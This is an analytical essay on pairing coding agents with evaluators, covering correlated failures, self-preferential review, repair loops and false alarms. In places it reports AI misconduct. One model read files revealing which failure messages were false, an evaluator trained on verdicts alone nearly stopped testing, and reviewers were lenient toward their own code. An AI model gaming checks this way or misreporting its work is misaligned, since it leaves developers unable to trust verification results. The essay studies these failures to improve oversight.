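| Context | It never reads the generator's conversation, explanations or tests | It reads that retries are safe and reruns the test that waits for each reply |
| Source code | It works from the specification and the running program | It sees that the handler looks up each key and concludes that retries are covered |
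| Model | It runs on a different model | Both agents overlook slow replies for the same reason |
| Control | The generator can't start, configure or stop it | The generator requests a check only of payments that succeed at once |
| Incentive | Its objective doesn't depend on the generator's success | Its instructions reward finished work, so it approves |

Real evaluators are independent in some ways and not others. Claude Code's built-in evaluator runs on a smaller model than the coding agent it judges, but it reads that agent's whole conversation. The evaluator in Anthropic's March harness had its own context window, but it ran on the same model as the generator and negotiated the sprint contract with the generator.

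A language model's incentive is whatever its instructions or training reward. Sion and April also forbid the evaluator to repair the code, because doing so would make it a second builder with a builder's incentives. This seems sensible, but neither they nor anyone else discussed below varied control or incentive while holding the rest constant. The measurements concern context, source code and model.

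### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

An error stays silent after checking only if the generator makes it and the evaluator accepts it:

$$\Pr[\text{silent error}] = \Pr[\text{wrong}] \times \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}]$$

The evaluator's overall error rate can be much lower than the last term, so using it instead can greatly underestimate silent errors. Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 submissions, of which 50 are wrong. It accepts 940 of the 950 correct ones and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. That makes 950 right verdicts and an overall error rate of 5%, but 940 of those right verdicts are on correct code. The evaluator accepts 80% of the wrong submissions, so silent errors occur in 5% times 80%, or 4%, of the work. Multiplying by the overall error rate would give 0.25%.

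The 80% also applies to only one generator. An evaluator might catch most of a weak model's mistakes but few of the errors that a strong model leaves after testing its own work. A developer who measures the evaluator on bugs from a different generator can therefore get a misleading figure.

### Why separate programs fail together

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software reliable through N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. If the programs failed independently, two that each failed on 1% of inputs would both fail on only 0.01%.

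In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical reason to expect more joint failures than that. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The joint failure rate is the average of this over all inputs $X$ that the system receives:

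$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the rate under independence. The variance can't be negative, so the joint rate is never below that rate, and it equals that rate only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that programs fail on 90% of inputs with probability 0.01 and on the other 10% with probability 0.5. A single program then fails at a rate of

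$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$$

Independence would give a joint rate of $0.059^2$, or about 0.35%. The actual joint rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.025$$

which is about 2.5%, or seven times as high.

The same argument applies to checking, where the generator fails by getting an input wrong and the evaluator fails by overlooking the mistake. In the example, the evaluator's chance of overlooking a mistake is 5.9% averaged over all inputs, but about 43% averaged over the inputs the generator got wrong. The second figure is higher because 85% of the generator's failures come from the hard tenth of the inputs, where the evaluator is also weak.

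Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs written by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. The joint rate is then the average of $\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)$, and it can fall below the rate under independence if one method does well on the inputs where the other does badly. This is the theoretical case for running the evaluator on a different model. Suppose another model overlooks 5% of the easy inputs and 40% of the hard ones. It is a worse evaluator on average, overlooking 8.5% of inputs instead of 5.9%, but it reduces joint failures from 2.5% to 2.0% because it overlooks fewer of the hard inputs, where the generator fails most often.

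In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from radar points whether to authorise the launch of a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before running on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Later work by the same team traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

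*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of programmers. The agents combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. On the million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

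Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle containing them, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous, while the smallest containing circle is only as wide as the distance between the outer two points. Agents made this mistake in all three languages and with several harnesses.

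Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original average, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. The worst trio and the trio at the 95th percentile both failed on 419 inputs, so nearly all the remaining failures seem to come from one group of inputs that many programs got wrong. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting.

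In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of majority voting. They took programs by twelve models for 224 contest-style problems and calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if the programs failed independently. Trios of programs from one model achieved 27% of that improvement, and trios from mixed models achieved 44%. Different prompts made very little difference, even when one asked for an unconventional solution. This suggests that telling an evaluator to think differently from the generator won't make it do so.

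Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. These are the cases where a developer most needs the evaluator. Most of the models were small or old, but Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller overlap between the stronger ones too.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers. If the evaluator works out its own expected result and makes a different mistake from the coding agent, the results disagree and somebody can investigate, but the error goes unnoticed if both agents arrive at the same wrong answer.

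In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

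Two models from the same company agreed in their errors slightly more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. So a developer who pairs two leading models from rival companies may get less independence than they expect.

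Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Shared mistakes are enough to cause this, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it gave the same answer. A judge also marks down a model that answers correctly where the judge was wrong.

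More judges don't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A panel of evaluators could likewise outvote the one member that flagged slow replies, so a single well-supported objection should count for more than the votes against it.

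*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Software differs from exam questions and forecasts, but different coding agents also struggle with the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents the same 280 chains of requests. On the first attempt, all ten completed 16% of the chains and all ten failed another 16%. If their failures had been unrelated, fewer than one chain would have been in either group.

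### A fresh conversation on the same model

Sion and April tested context and model independence separately. They registered their main hypotheses, models and budgets before the runs, which left them less room to choose an analysis that suited the results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, five times each, and wrote tests for them. Another instance of Sonnet 5.5 then wrote tests in a fresh conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. GPT-5.5, from another provider, did the same. Sion and April counted how many of the 46 seeded faults each set of tests detected.

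| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17 faults) | Equipment loans (15 faults) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The generator | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh conversation | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh evaluator did better than the generator on 11 faults, worse on one, and equally well on the other 34. If context had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur in about 0.6% of such experiments. The best evidence comes from the room booking service. A model from Mistral wrote its specification and faults, so Sion and April couldn't have designed them to suit their theory. Separation didn't help on the equipment loans service, where the generator and the fresh evaluator each found the same 14 faults in every run.

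Most of the faults that made the difference were in interactions that the generator had built correctly but not tested, such as the link between a payment key and its user. In the documents and payments service, the fresh evaluator detected two such faults in 6 of 10 chances, while the generator's tests never detected them.

The fresh context may not have caused the gain. The evaluator used about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure a model's work) on top of what the generator had used. It also received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them. A generator with the same extra budget and hints might have found more faults too. When the evaluator worked from the specification alone, without the altered versions, it detected 90.6%, about halfway between the two results.

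The result for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence still. It comes from one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it is less good at writing these tests, not because it is more independent. It also used only about 70,000 tokens. A defect in the software that ran the tests had lowered both evaluators' scores by discarding valid tests written in a common format. After correcting this, Sion and April counted 196 detections out of a possible 230 for the generator's own tests, 221 for the same model in a fresh conversation, and 200 for GPT-5.5, which comes from another provider.

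A bigger limitation is that the generator built no faulty programs, so the evaluators had no natural errors to catch. The 95.4% therefore can't supply the missing term in the formula for silent errors. A seeded fault may be easy to notice, whereas an error left by a strong generator has already escaped one round of testing.

In the same study, evaluators that could read the program from the start detected 93.7% of the faults, slightly more than those that had only the specification, but they did not ask about the ambiguities that the others had raised. Evaluators that wrote tests from the specification before opening the code had the highest detection rate and still asked those questions. An evaluator can follow this order with little drawback, provided that it can't delete its earlier tests once it has seen the code.

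### A tester that never sees the source

Hamdi and colleagues separated the roles more completely in an exploratory part of their finite element study. A coder wrote each program. A tester received the specification and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but not read. The two kept separate conversation histories. The tester reran its accumulated tests on each new version and sent back written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the test code. Only the tester could submit the program, so the coder couldn't declare the job finished or change anything after the last test.

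In one example, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that calculates how a rubber-like material deforms. Its result differed from a known solution by only about $10^{-11}$. But when GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, the program failed 7 of its 15 tests. After Fable corrected one formula, Astra moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should then have moved by that amount too, but one didn't. Fable found a second wrong formula, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the researchers' independent checks.

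Hamdi and colleagues tried both models in both roles on 17 tasks, with five attempts at each. They compared the results with programs each model wrote alone.

| | Astra writes the code | Fable writes the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong programs out of 85, written alone | 15 | 11 |
| Wrong programs out of 85, approved by the other model | 6 | 10 |
| Chance that three attempts all succeed, alone | 68.8% | 79.4% |
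| Chance that three attempts all succeed, with a tester | 88.8% | 84.7% |

The 88.8% is the highest consistency that Hamdi and colleagues observed in any set-up, but about 9% of the approved programs (16 of 170) were still wrong. With Astra as the coder, all six errors came from two of the 17 tasks. Judging by the published scores, the pair got one of these tasks wrong in four of five attempts and the other in two of five. Eckhardt and Lee's argument predicts this pattern, in which two agents fail together on a few hard cases and almost never elsewhere.

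The improvement over working alone is hard to attribute to the tester, because the coder in the two-agent trial could also run its program and revise it. A model working alone had to write its program in a single response, without running any code. Without a separate tester, being able to run code raised Claude Opus 5's chance of three successes from 65.9% to 77.1%. A gain of that size would account for about half of Astra's improvement and all of Fable's. Fable's count of wrong programs hardly changed, even with both a tester and the ability to run code.

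The trial also never paired a model with itself. A second instance of Astra might have tested Astra's code as well as Fable did, or much worse. Hamdi and colleagues recommend comparing pairs with single agents that have the same computing budget, which would at least show whether the second role is worth having.

### When a model reviews its own code

In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, every model reviewed its own code and the code of the nine others, so the results also show whether models favour their own work. The researchers didn't tell the reviewing models which model had written the code, and they removed identifying details from each project's history.

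The three GPT models did so strongly:

| | Their own code | Code by the other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong code accepted | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Correct code rejected | 14–34% | 45–61% |

The GPT models were far more lenient with their own code than with other models' code, but not much worse at telling whether it was right. They accepted more of the errors in their own code (top row), but they also rejected less of the correct work (bottom row). For each model, the sizes of these two changes differed by less than 10 percentage points. The top row alone therefore overstates the benefit of having a different model review the code.

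Since the reviewers didn't know who had written each program, they may have judged it by how closely it resembled the solution they would have written. A model would then pass its own code even when it was wrong, and would often fail another model's code. Kim and colleagues' judges made a simpler version of the same mistake. Cuadron and Gupta didn't test this explanation, and a model might also recognise its own style.

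Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. The preference was smaller or absent among the lenient reviewers. It was 5 points for Claude Opus 5 and 4 for GLM-5.3, and the other four showed no clear difference. Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer overall, so its failure to catch its own errors is a serious gap. If 5% of submissions were wrong, about 4.6% of submissions would contain undetected errors when it reviewed its own code, and 3.8% when it reviewed other models' code.

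Replacing Opus 5.5 as the reviewer of its own code would not obviously help. The other lenient reviewers accepted 89% to 95% of all wrong code, so if a developer used one of them instead, its lower ability would probably cancel out about as much as its independence added. The strict GPT reviewers would catch more of Opus 5.5's errors, but they would also reject around half of its correct work.

### Which separation is worth paying for

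Sion and April's fresh evaluator detected 95% of seeded faults, while the best of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers accepted 77% of wrong code. Both started from a fresh context. The source of the errors helps explain the difference. Two outside models wrote 32 of the 46 seeded faults, and Sion and April wrote the other 14 for a service whose subtle interactions they had designed with the results of a pilot in mind. None were the generator's own mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the wrong programs came from tasks that an agent had failed, usually after running tests, so they were disproportionately hard cases. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the 95% is closer to an evaluator's average performance, while the 77% reflects its performance where the generator has already gone wrong. The tasks also differed, since Sion and April's evaluator wrote tests for known changes, while Cuadron and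 Gupta's reviewers had to decide whether a program was acceptable.

Giving the evaluator a fresh conversation is the easiest separation to justify. It adds little work beyond the evaluation itself, and it helps when the generator's tests are incomplete. It helps much less when the generator and evaluator misread the task in the same way.

The evidence on using a different model as the evaluator is mixed. Voting helped mixed models more in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, and the GPT reviewers were much too easy on themselves. But GPT-5.5 found fewer faults than a second Sonnet 5.5, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share their errors. These results are compatible because changing the model may reduce the overlap in what the agents overlook, and may also make the evaluator better or worse at its job. In the earlier numerical example, the other model was the better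 evaluator because it did better on the hard inputs, even though it was less accurate on average. If it had overlooked 60% of the hard inputs, joint failures would have risen to 3%, cancelling the benefit of its independence.

A developer can't tell from company names which of these cases applies, but can find out by testing each candidate evaluator, including the generator's own model in a fresh conversation, on a set of correct and faulty programs like the one used to tune an evaluator's prompt. The faulty programs must be ones that this generator submitted as finished. The generator's own model may outperform the other candidates, as it outperformed GPT-5.5.

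Some checks don't need a model to identify the right case to test. Sion and April's framework includes fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of varied inputs. For the payment endpoint, a simple script could vary the card company's response time between zero and twenty seconds and repeat every request after ten seconds. It would soon produce a double charge, even if neither the generator nor the evaluator had accounted for slow replies. Somebody still has to decide to vary the response time, but that is easier than guessing which delay will break the handler.

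## From a verdict to a repair

After a script exposes the double charge, the generator still has to fix the handler, and the fix can break something else. For example, the new handler might treat any second payment from the same card within 15 seconds as a retry. This would stop the double charge, but a customer who bought two coffees within 15 seconds would pay for only one.

Detection therefore lowers the error rate only if the generator repairs the fault and leaves the rest working. Let $e$ be the share of submissions that are wrong. The evaluator rejects a share $d$ of the wrong submissions, and the generator repairs a share $r$ of those. The evaluator also rejects a share $f$ of the correct submissions, and the generator breaks a share $b$ of those while trying to fix them. After one round, the share of wrong work is

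$$e' = e(1 - d\,r) + (1-e)\,f\,b$$

A better evaluator raises $d$ or lowers $f$. The other two terms, $r$ and $b$, depend on the generator and on the evaluator's feedback.

### What the evaluator can send back

| Feedback | With the payment endpoint | What the generator gains | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bit | "Verification failed" | It knows that something is wrong | It changes the wrong thing, or tries variants until one passes |
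| Name of a failing test | "test_retry_while_first_payment_is_pending" | It knows which behaviour to examine | It guesses what the test does and handles only that |
| Counterexample | The card company answers after 12 seconds, the app retries after 10, and there are two charges | It can reproduce the failure | It handles only that delay |
| Written diagnosis | "The handler saves the key too late" | It has a suspected cause, and perhaps a fix | It follows a wrong explanation |
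| Test code | The whole test, with its expected results | It knows exactly what the check measures | It writes code for those inputs and results |

More detailed feedback usually makes a repair easier, but it also makes the check less independent. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) points out that test output becomes part of the diagnosis once an agent uses it to choose the next edit. Passing the same test is then weaker evidence that the code is correct.

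*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an early indication of the size of this effect. It compared several kinds of feedback on two programming tasks. When GPT-4 translated programs from C++ to Python, its success rate rose from 77.3% without feedback to 80.9% when it was told only that a translation was wrong, and to 88.8% when it also saw the test results. Those same tests decided its score. On a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 saw only one of the three tests for each problem. Its success rate was 72.8% without feedback, 78.8% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and 80.6% when it also saw the test result. Seeing test results therefore added about 8 points in the first task and 2 in the second. Some of the larger gain may have come from fitting the visible tests, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

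*ExecCritic* (2026) addresses this in training. The repairing agent sees the results of one test but not its source. A patch that passes this test but fails the full suite earns a reward of 0.2, while one that passes both earns 1.0.

Models also differ greatly in how well they use feedback. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models five attempts at short Python problems. With independent attempts, the best and worst models were 10.8 percentage points apart. When the models received details of the tests their last attempt had failed, the gap grew to 51.7 points. A developer who chose a generator by testing the models on ten problems with independent attempts would have got one that solved, on average, 70.8% of new problems with feedback. Testing the models on the same number of problems, but with three attempts with feedback, would have raised that average to 96.8%.

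Across their benchmarks, Yen and colleagues also found that some models resubmitted their answer unchanged. Others addressed every point in the feedback but broke a requirement they had previously met, as in the example of the two coffees.

### Whether an explanation helps

A model repairs code more successfully when the diagnosis is more accurate. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), GPT-4 repaired 1.58 times as many programs when an experienced programmer explained the errors as when it explained them itself. Weaker models also did better with a stronger model's feedback than with their own.

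Results with newer agents are mixed and come from very few runs. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) reports that agents with a written diagnosis repaired none of three tasks, while agents without one repaired one. In another comparison, agents given a record of the program's execution and a written note made two repairs in six attempts, while agents given only the record made none. A successful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was right, because an agent can fix a fault after reading a partly false explanation of it.

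In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to return a verdict, a diagnosis and a counterexample for contest programs. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then used Arbiter's feedback to revise its solutions to the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its expected score was 385 points, compared with 335 with feedback from the contest's own judging system. The official judge is authoritative and Arbiter can be wrong, but the judge usually gives only a verdict or a score. Arbiter's feedback also didn't count toward the limit of 50 submissions per problem, so its explanations may not account for the whole difference in score.

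The training shows why an evaluator should have to produce a counterexample. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the model almost stopped testing, dropping from 4.9 tool calls per program to fewer than one. Its verdicts on new programs were right only 56 to 58% of the time. The final version earned most of its reward for producing an input that broke the program and very little for a correct rejection without evidence.

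No such evidence exists for an acceptance, since failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that there is none. Deng and colleagues tried penalising wrong acceptances, which end the repair loop with the fault still in place, but they left the penalty out. On the harder contest problems, it raised the share of acceptances that were right from 78% to 81% but lowered the share of correct programs that the model accepted from 77% to 63%.

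### Repairing with one bit

Cuadron and Gupta measured what a generator can do when it learns only that its work has failed. Hidden tests checked the code, so no model had to judge it. After a failure, the generator received a message that external verification had failed and an instruction to fix the project without modifying or creating test files. It had one repair round before the next request.

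In the version with all ten agents, each repair took place in a fresh conversation. The share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three agents it could be chance. Repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 points, though for six agents this increase could be chance. Cuadron and Gupta blame the fresh conversation, because the agent has to relearn how the code works before it can fix it.

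In a second version, five models continued the conversation in which they had made the mistake. They repaired 29 to 45% of their mistakes in one round. After a successful repair, Claude Fable 5 failed the next request 5.7% of the time, close to the 3.8% after work that was right from the start. After an unsuccessful repair, it failed 22.7% of the time. Some of that gap may be because the mistakes it repaired were in easier parts of the project. Restarting three of the models in a fresh conversation without any message did not help, so the message itself mattered.

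Cuadron and Gupta also had two models receive the same message again after each failed repair, up to eight times:

| Feedback | Misses repaired by GPT-5.6 | Misses repaired by Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Failed", one round | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| "Failed", two rounds | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| "Failed", three rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| "Failed", four rounds | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| "Failed", eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |
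| Names of the failing tests, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% |

One round of feedback that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. This is a little surprising, because *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) classes test names as feedback an agent can't act on unless they come with the source files involved. But a test's name can show which behaviour failed, even if it doesn't show where the fault is. For example, one hidden test in Cuadron and Gupta's projects is named "test_serialize_dict_with_name".

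Names helped in fresh conversations too. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round with the names and 16.8% without them. GPT-6.1 repaired 37.1% with them and 12.6% without. Neither model caught up after four rounds of the bare message. But rounds with names broke a working test about 12% of the time, versus 5 to 7% for the bare message, because the agents changed more code.

### What a false alarm costs

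Those messages were always justified. To test the effect of unjustified ones, Cuadron and Gupta ran GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains and sometimes told them that correct work had failed. The models still received a message after every real failure and kept the same conversation throughout.

| Chains completed, out of 100 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 44 | 49 |
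| Messages after real failures only | 60 | 64 |
| Also after 10% of correct submissions | 58 | 64 |
| Also after 50% of correct submissions | 47 | 53 |

Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the score by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of them eliminated most of the gain, and false alarms then accounted for about a third of all model calls.

The models resubmitted correct work unchanged after only about 1% of false alarms. In 97 to 98% of cases they changed something and the code still passed, and in 1.4 to 1.7% they broke it. In a first run of the experiment, GPT-5.6 resubmitted unchanged work after 11% of false alarms, but in some attempts it had found and read files that revealed which alarms were false. Cuadron and Gupta moved the files out of reach and ran the experiment again. An evaluator's records also need to be kept where the model being evaluated can't read them.

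False alarms did more harm in fresh conversations, where 3.5 to 11.4% of them led the agent to break a working test, depending on the model and the alarm rate. When Opus 5.5 received false alarms on half of its correct work, it completed 67 of 100 chains, compared with 76 when every alarm was justified and 69 with no messages.

These figures can be used in the formula for a model reviewer, which both misses faults and raises false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 50 of them faulty, a reviewer with Opus 5.5's error rates would catch about 11 faults and raise 74 false alarms, while one with GPT-6 Astra's rates would catch about 30 and raise 555. Suppose the generator learns only that its work has failed and has one round to respond.

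| Faulty submissions left, out of 1,000 | Lenient reviewer (Opus 5.5's rates) | Strict reviewer (GPT-6 Astra's rates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 50 | 50 |
| Repair in the same conversation: 45% of faults repaired, 1.7% of correct work broken | 46 | 46 |
| Repair in a fresh conversation: 12.6% of faults repaired, 4.2% of correct work broken | 52 | 70 |

The second row uses GPT-6 Astra's results as a generator and the third uses GPT-6.1's. In the same conversation, the strict reviewer's extra detections bring no advantage because the generator breaks about 9 correct submissions while repairing 14 faulty ones. In a fresh conversation, both reviewers leave more faults than there were at the start. The calculation is rough, since the rates come from different experiments and a real reviewer would normally give reasons. But it shows that an evaluator can make the work worse even if it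 catches more than half of the faults.

### Disputing a rejection

A generator that receives only "failed" has no evidence with which to dispute the verdict. In Sion and April's design, the evaluator returns the requests that caused the failure, the behaviour it observed and the guarantee that behaviour violated. It doesn't suggest a fix. The generator may reject this counterexample if it contradicts the specification.

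Sion and April's results show why it needs this right. They simulated a release gate that blocked a program if it failed any of the evaluator's tests. All the programs were correct, but the gate blocked 14 of 15 when it used tests from the same-model evaluator that had worked from both the specification and the code. Most of the blocks came from the defect in the researchers' test runner, which called every test without its arguments, so tests designed to run on several inputs failed on any program. After they corrected this, the gate still blocked 8 of 15.

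Genuine false oracles made up only 0.7 to 2.3% of the evaluators' tests, but a single one is enough to block a program. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 tests and each has a 0.7% chance of being a false oracle, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.993^{100} \approx 0.50$$

Discarding the tests that a correct reference program failed reduced the number of blocked programs from 8 to 2. Both remaining blocks came from tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters the computer can't encode. The specification didn't settle this, and the reference program happened to accept such passwords. Ordinary projects usually have no reference program, so somebody has to examine the disputed tests.

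The generators received counterexamples from some of these invalid tests, but none broke its program in response. In one run, the generator objected that the evaluator's tests were failing because they lacked arguments, and it left its code unchanged. Its objection revealed the defect in the test runner. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were told to fix the project but had no evidence to examine, which may be why they almost always changed correct code.

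A generator that can object to counterexamples may reject a valid one because it has judged its own code correct. Sion and April therefore leave the decision to a human, who sees which tests the generator disputes and why.

Their rule against the evaluator repairing the code also has a practical benefit. An evaluator that misses slow replies and then rewrites the handler will probably miss them again when it tests the new code. It would also have written both the code and the tests, which is self-validation. The rule can still allow some hints. In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, the tester could suggest corrections, but only the coder could change the program.

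### Three versions of one program

This exchange can take several rounds, as it did for that study's program for a rubber-like material. The first version by Fable, the coder, failed 7 of the 15 tests that Astra, the tester, had written.

Fable first corrected the tangent, which describes how the internal forces change as the material deforms. The program uses it to find the next approximation. The correction helped, but when Astra reran the same 15 tests on the second version, four still failed.

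Astra then wrote more tests, including the uniform shift of the boundary that left an interior point in the wrong place. That shift was a good counterexample because the result was recognizably wrong even without a reference solution. Fable traced the error to a derivative of the shape functions, which estimate the displacement inside each element from the displacements at its corners.

Astra could rewrite or remove earlier tests but had removed none, so the 27 tests that the third version passed covered the original failures as well as the new ones. Hamdi and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the same setup also approved some incorrect programs.

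### When to stop

A repair loop needs a limit because returns fall quickly. If $R_k$ is the share of faults repaired after $k$ rounds, the chance that round $k$ repairs a fault that survived every earlier round is

$$\frac{R_k - R_{k-1}}{1 - R_{k-1}}$$

For GPT-5.6, this chance was 30% in the first round, 12% in the second and 4% in the fifth. For both GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, it stayed between 2% and 5% from the fifth round to the eighth. The agents typically needed 17 to 19 model calls to repair a fault, but made more than 70 on a fault they never repaired. Chen and colleagues allowed ten rounds and found that most successful repairs finished within three, the limit Sion and April set.

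Three or four rounds seems a sensible limit for repeating the same message, but a loop can reasonably run longer if each round brings new evidence. Hamdi and colleagues allowed up to 50 versions of each program, and none of their 170 runs with a separate tester ended because it ran out of resources. A harness could therefore apply the limit only to rounds that bring no progress. After two rejections without details, for example, it could send the name of a failing test or a counterexample.

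To measure progress, the evaluator must keep its tests and rerun them all on every version. If a repair breaks a test that used to pass, the harness can return to the earlier version before trying again. Rajasekaran preferred some of the middle versions of his web pages, which is another reason to save every version. Repairs should continue in the conversation that produced the code where possible. If that conversation becomes too long, replacing it with a summary is not always safe, because Yen and colleagues found that summarising earlier attempts could lower the success rate.

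The generator's own tests are a poor guide to when to stop. *To Run or Not to Run* examined one group of failed repairs in which 81% of Claude Code's runs and all of Codex's had passed the agent's own tests at some point. The evaluator's tests also become less informative once their results have guided the repairs, so the evaluator can hold some back until the end, such as one for a slow reply with a different delay.

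If a guarantee still fails when the limit is reached, Sion and April's evaluator reports it as violated, and a person decides what to do. That person needs the counterexample, any objection from the generator and the versions tried so far. A dispute may show that the specification is incomplete, in which case another round of repair won't settle it. For example, if the agents disagree about what the app should receive when it retries a payment that is still pending, the shop's developer has to choose.

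## Gains from the harness compared with gains from a better model

A shop that wants fewer double charges can spend its money on an evaluator and several rounds of repair or on a stronger generator. To choose between them, its developer would need a comparison that changes only one thing, which few studies provide.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both set-ups should get the same tasks and be scored with hidden tests, because most of an agent's wrong submissions still pass the agent's own tests.

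Comparisons also need equal compute, because a generator and an evaluator together usually use more tokens than a single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gives each system one token limit per task, which includes hidden reasoning and is shared by all the system's agents. An earlier study that it examines had matched only the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of rounds. In practice, the single agent in that study took 7.2 turns per task and the team took 27.7.

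*PACE* (2026), an analysis of many such comparisons, adds that if one side has a verifier, the other should have it too. For example, if a single agent gets ten attempts, the other set-up's evaluator can pick the best one.

Finally, a comparison should change only one component at a time. Developers often rebuild their harness when a new model comes out, so the result shows only the combined effect. Comparing models at equal cost is fairer than comparing them at equal token counts because stronger models often cost more per token, but most of the studies below don't report enough data to calculate cost.

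### Three Claude models on the same chains

The chains of 20 requests that Cuadron and Gupta built come close to this standard. All ten models worked in the same simple harness, and hidden tests graded the final project. Three of the models are successive versions of Claude Opus, released within four months:

| | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Opus 5 (July) | Opus 5.5 (September) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
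| Chains completed, average of eight attempts | 39.2% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Chains completed, first attempt | 38.2% | 60.7% | 66.8% |
| First attempt, with a message after each failure | 44.6% | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| Model calls per chain, without messages | 367 | 401 | 216 |

The third row comes from the experiment with the bare failure message. The message raised completion by an average of 8 points across the ten models, while moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 raised it by 22 points. Opus 4.8 with the message still completed far fewer chains than Opus 5 without it.

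The next upgrade, from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, raised the completion rate by only 5 points, a much smaller gain, and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. Opus 5 with the message did about as well as Opus 5.5 alone. A developer comparing the gain from a check with the gain from an upgrade would therefore have reached different conclusions in July and in September.

The message came from the hidden tests, so it was more reliable than a verdict from any model reviewer. The gains of 6 to 9 points for these three models are therefore probably close to the most an evaluator could achieve with such a bare message and one repair round.

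With a reliable check, a weaker model can sometimes catch up with a stronger one. GLM-5.3 completed 46.4% of chains on its first attempt and 68.6% with the message, slightly more than Opus 5.5 completed alone. It needed about three times as many model calls (684 compared with 217).

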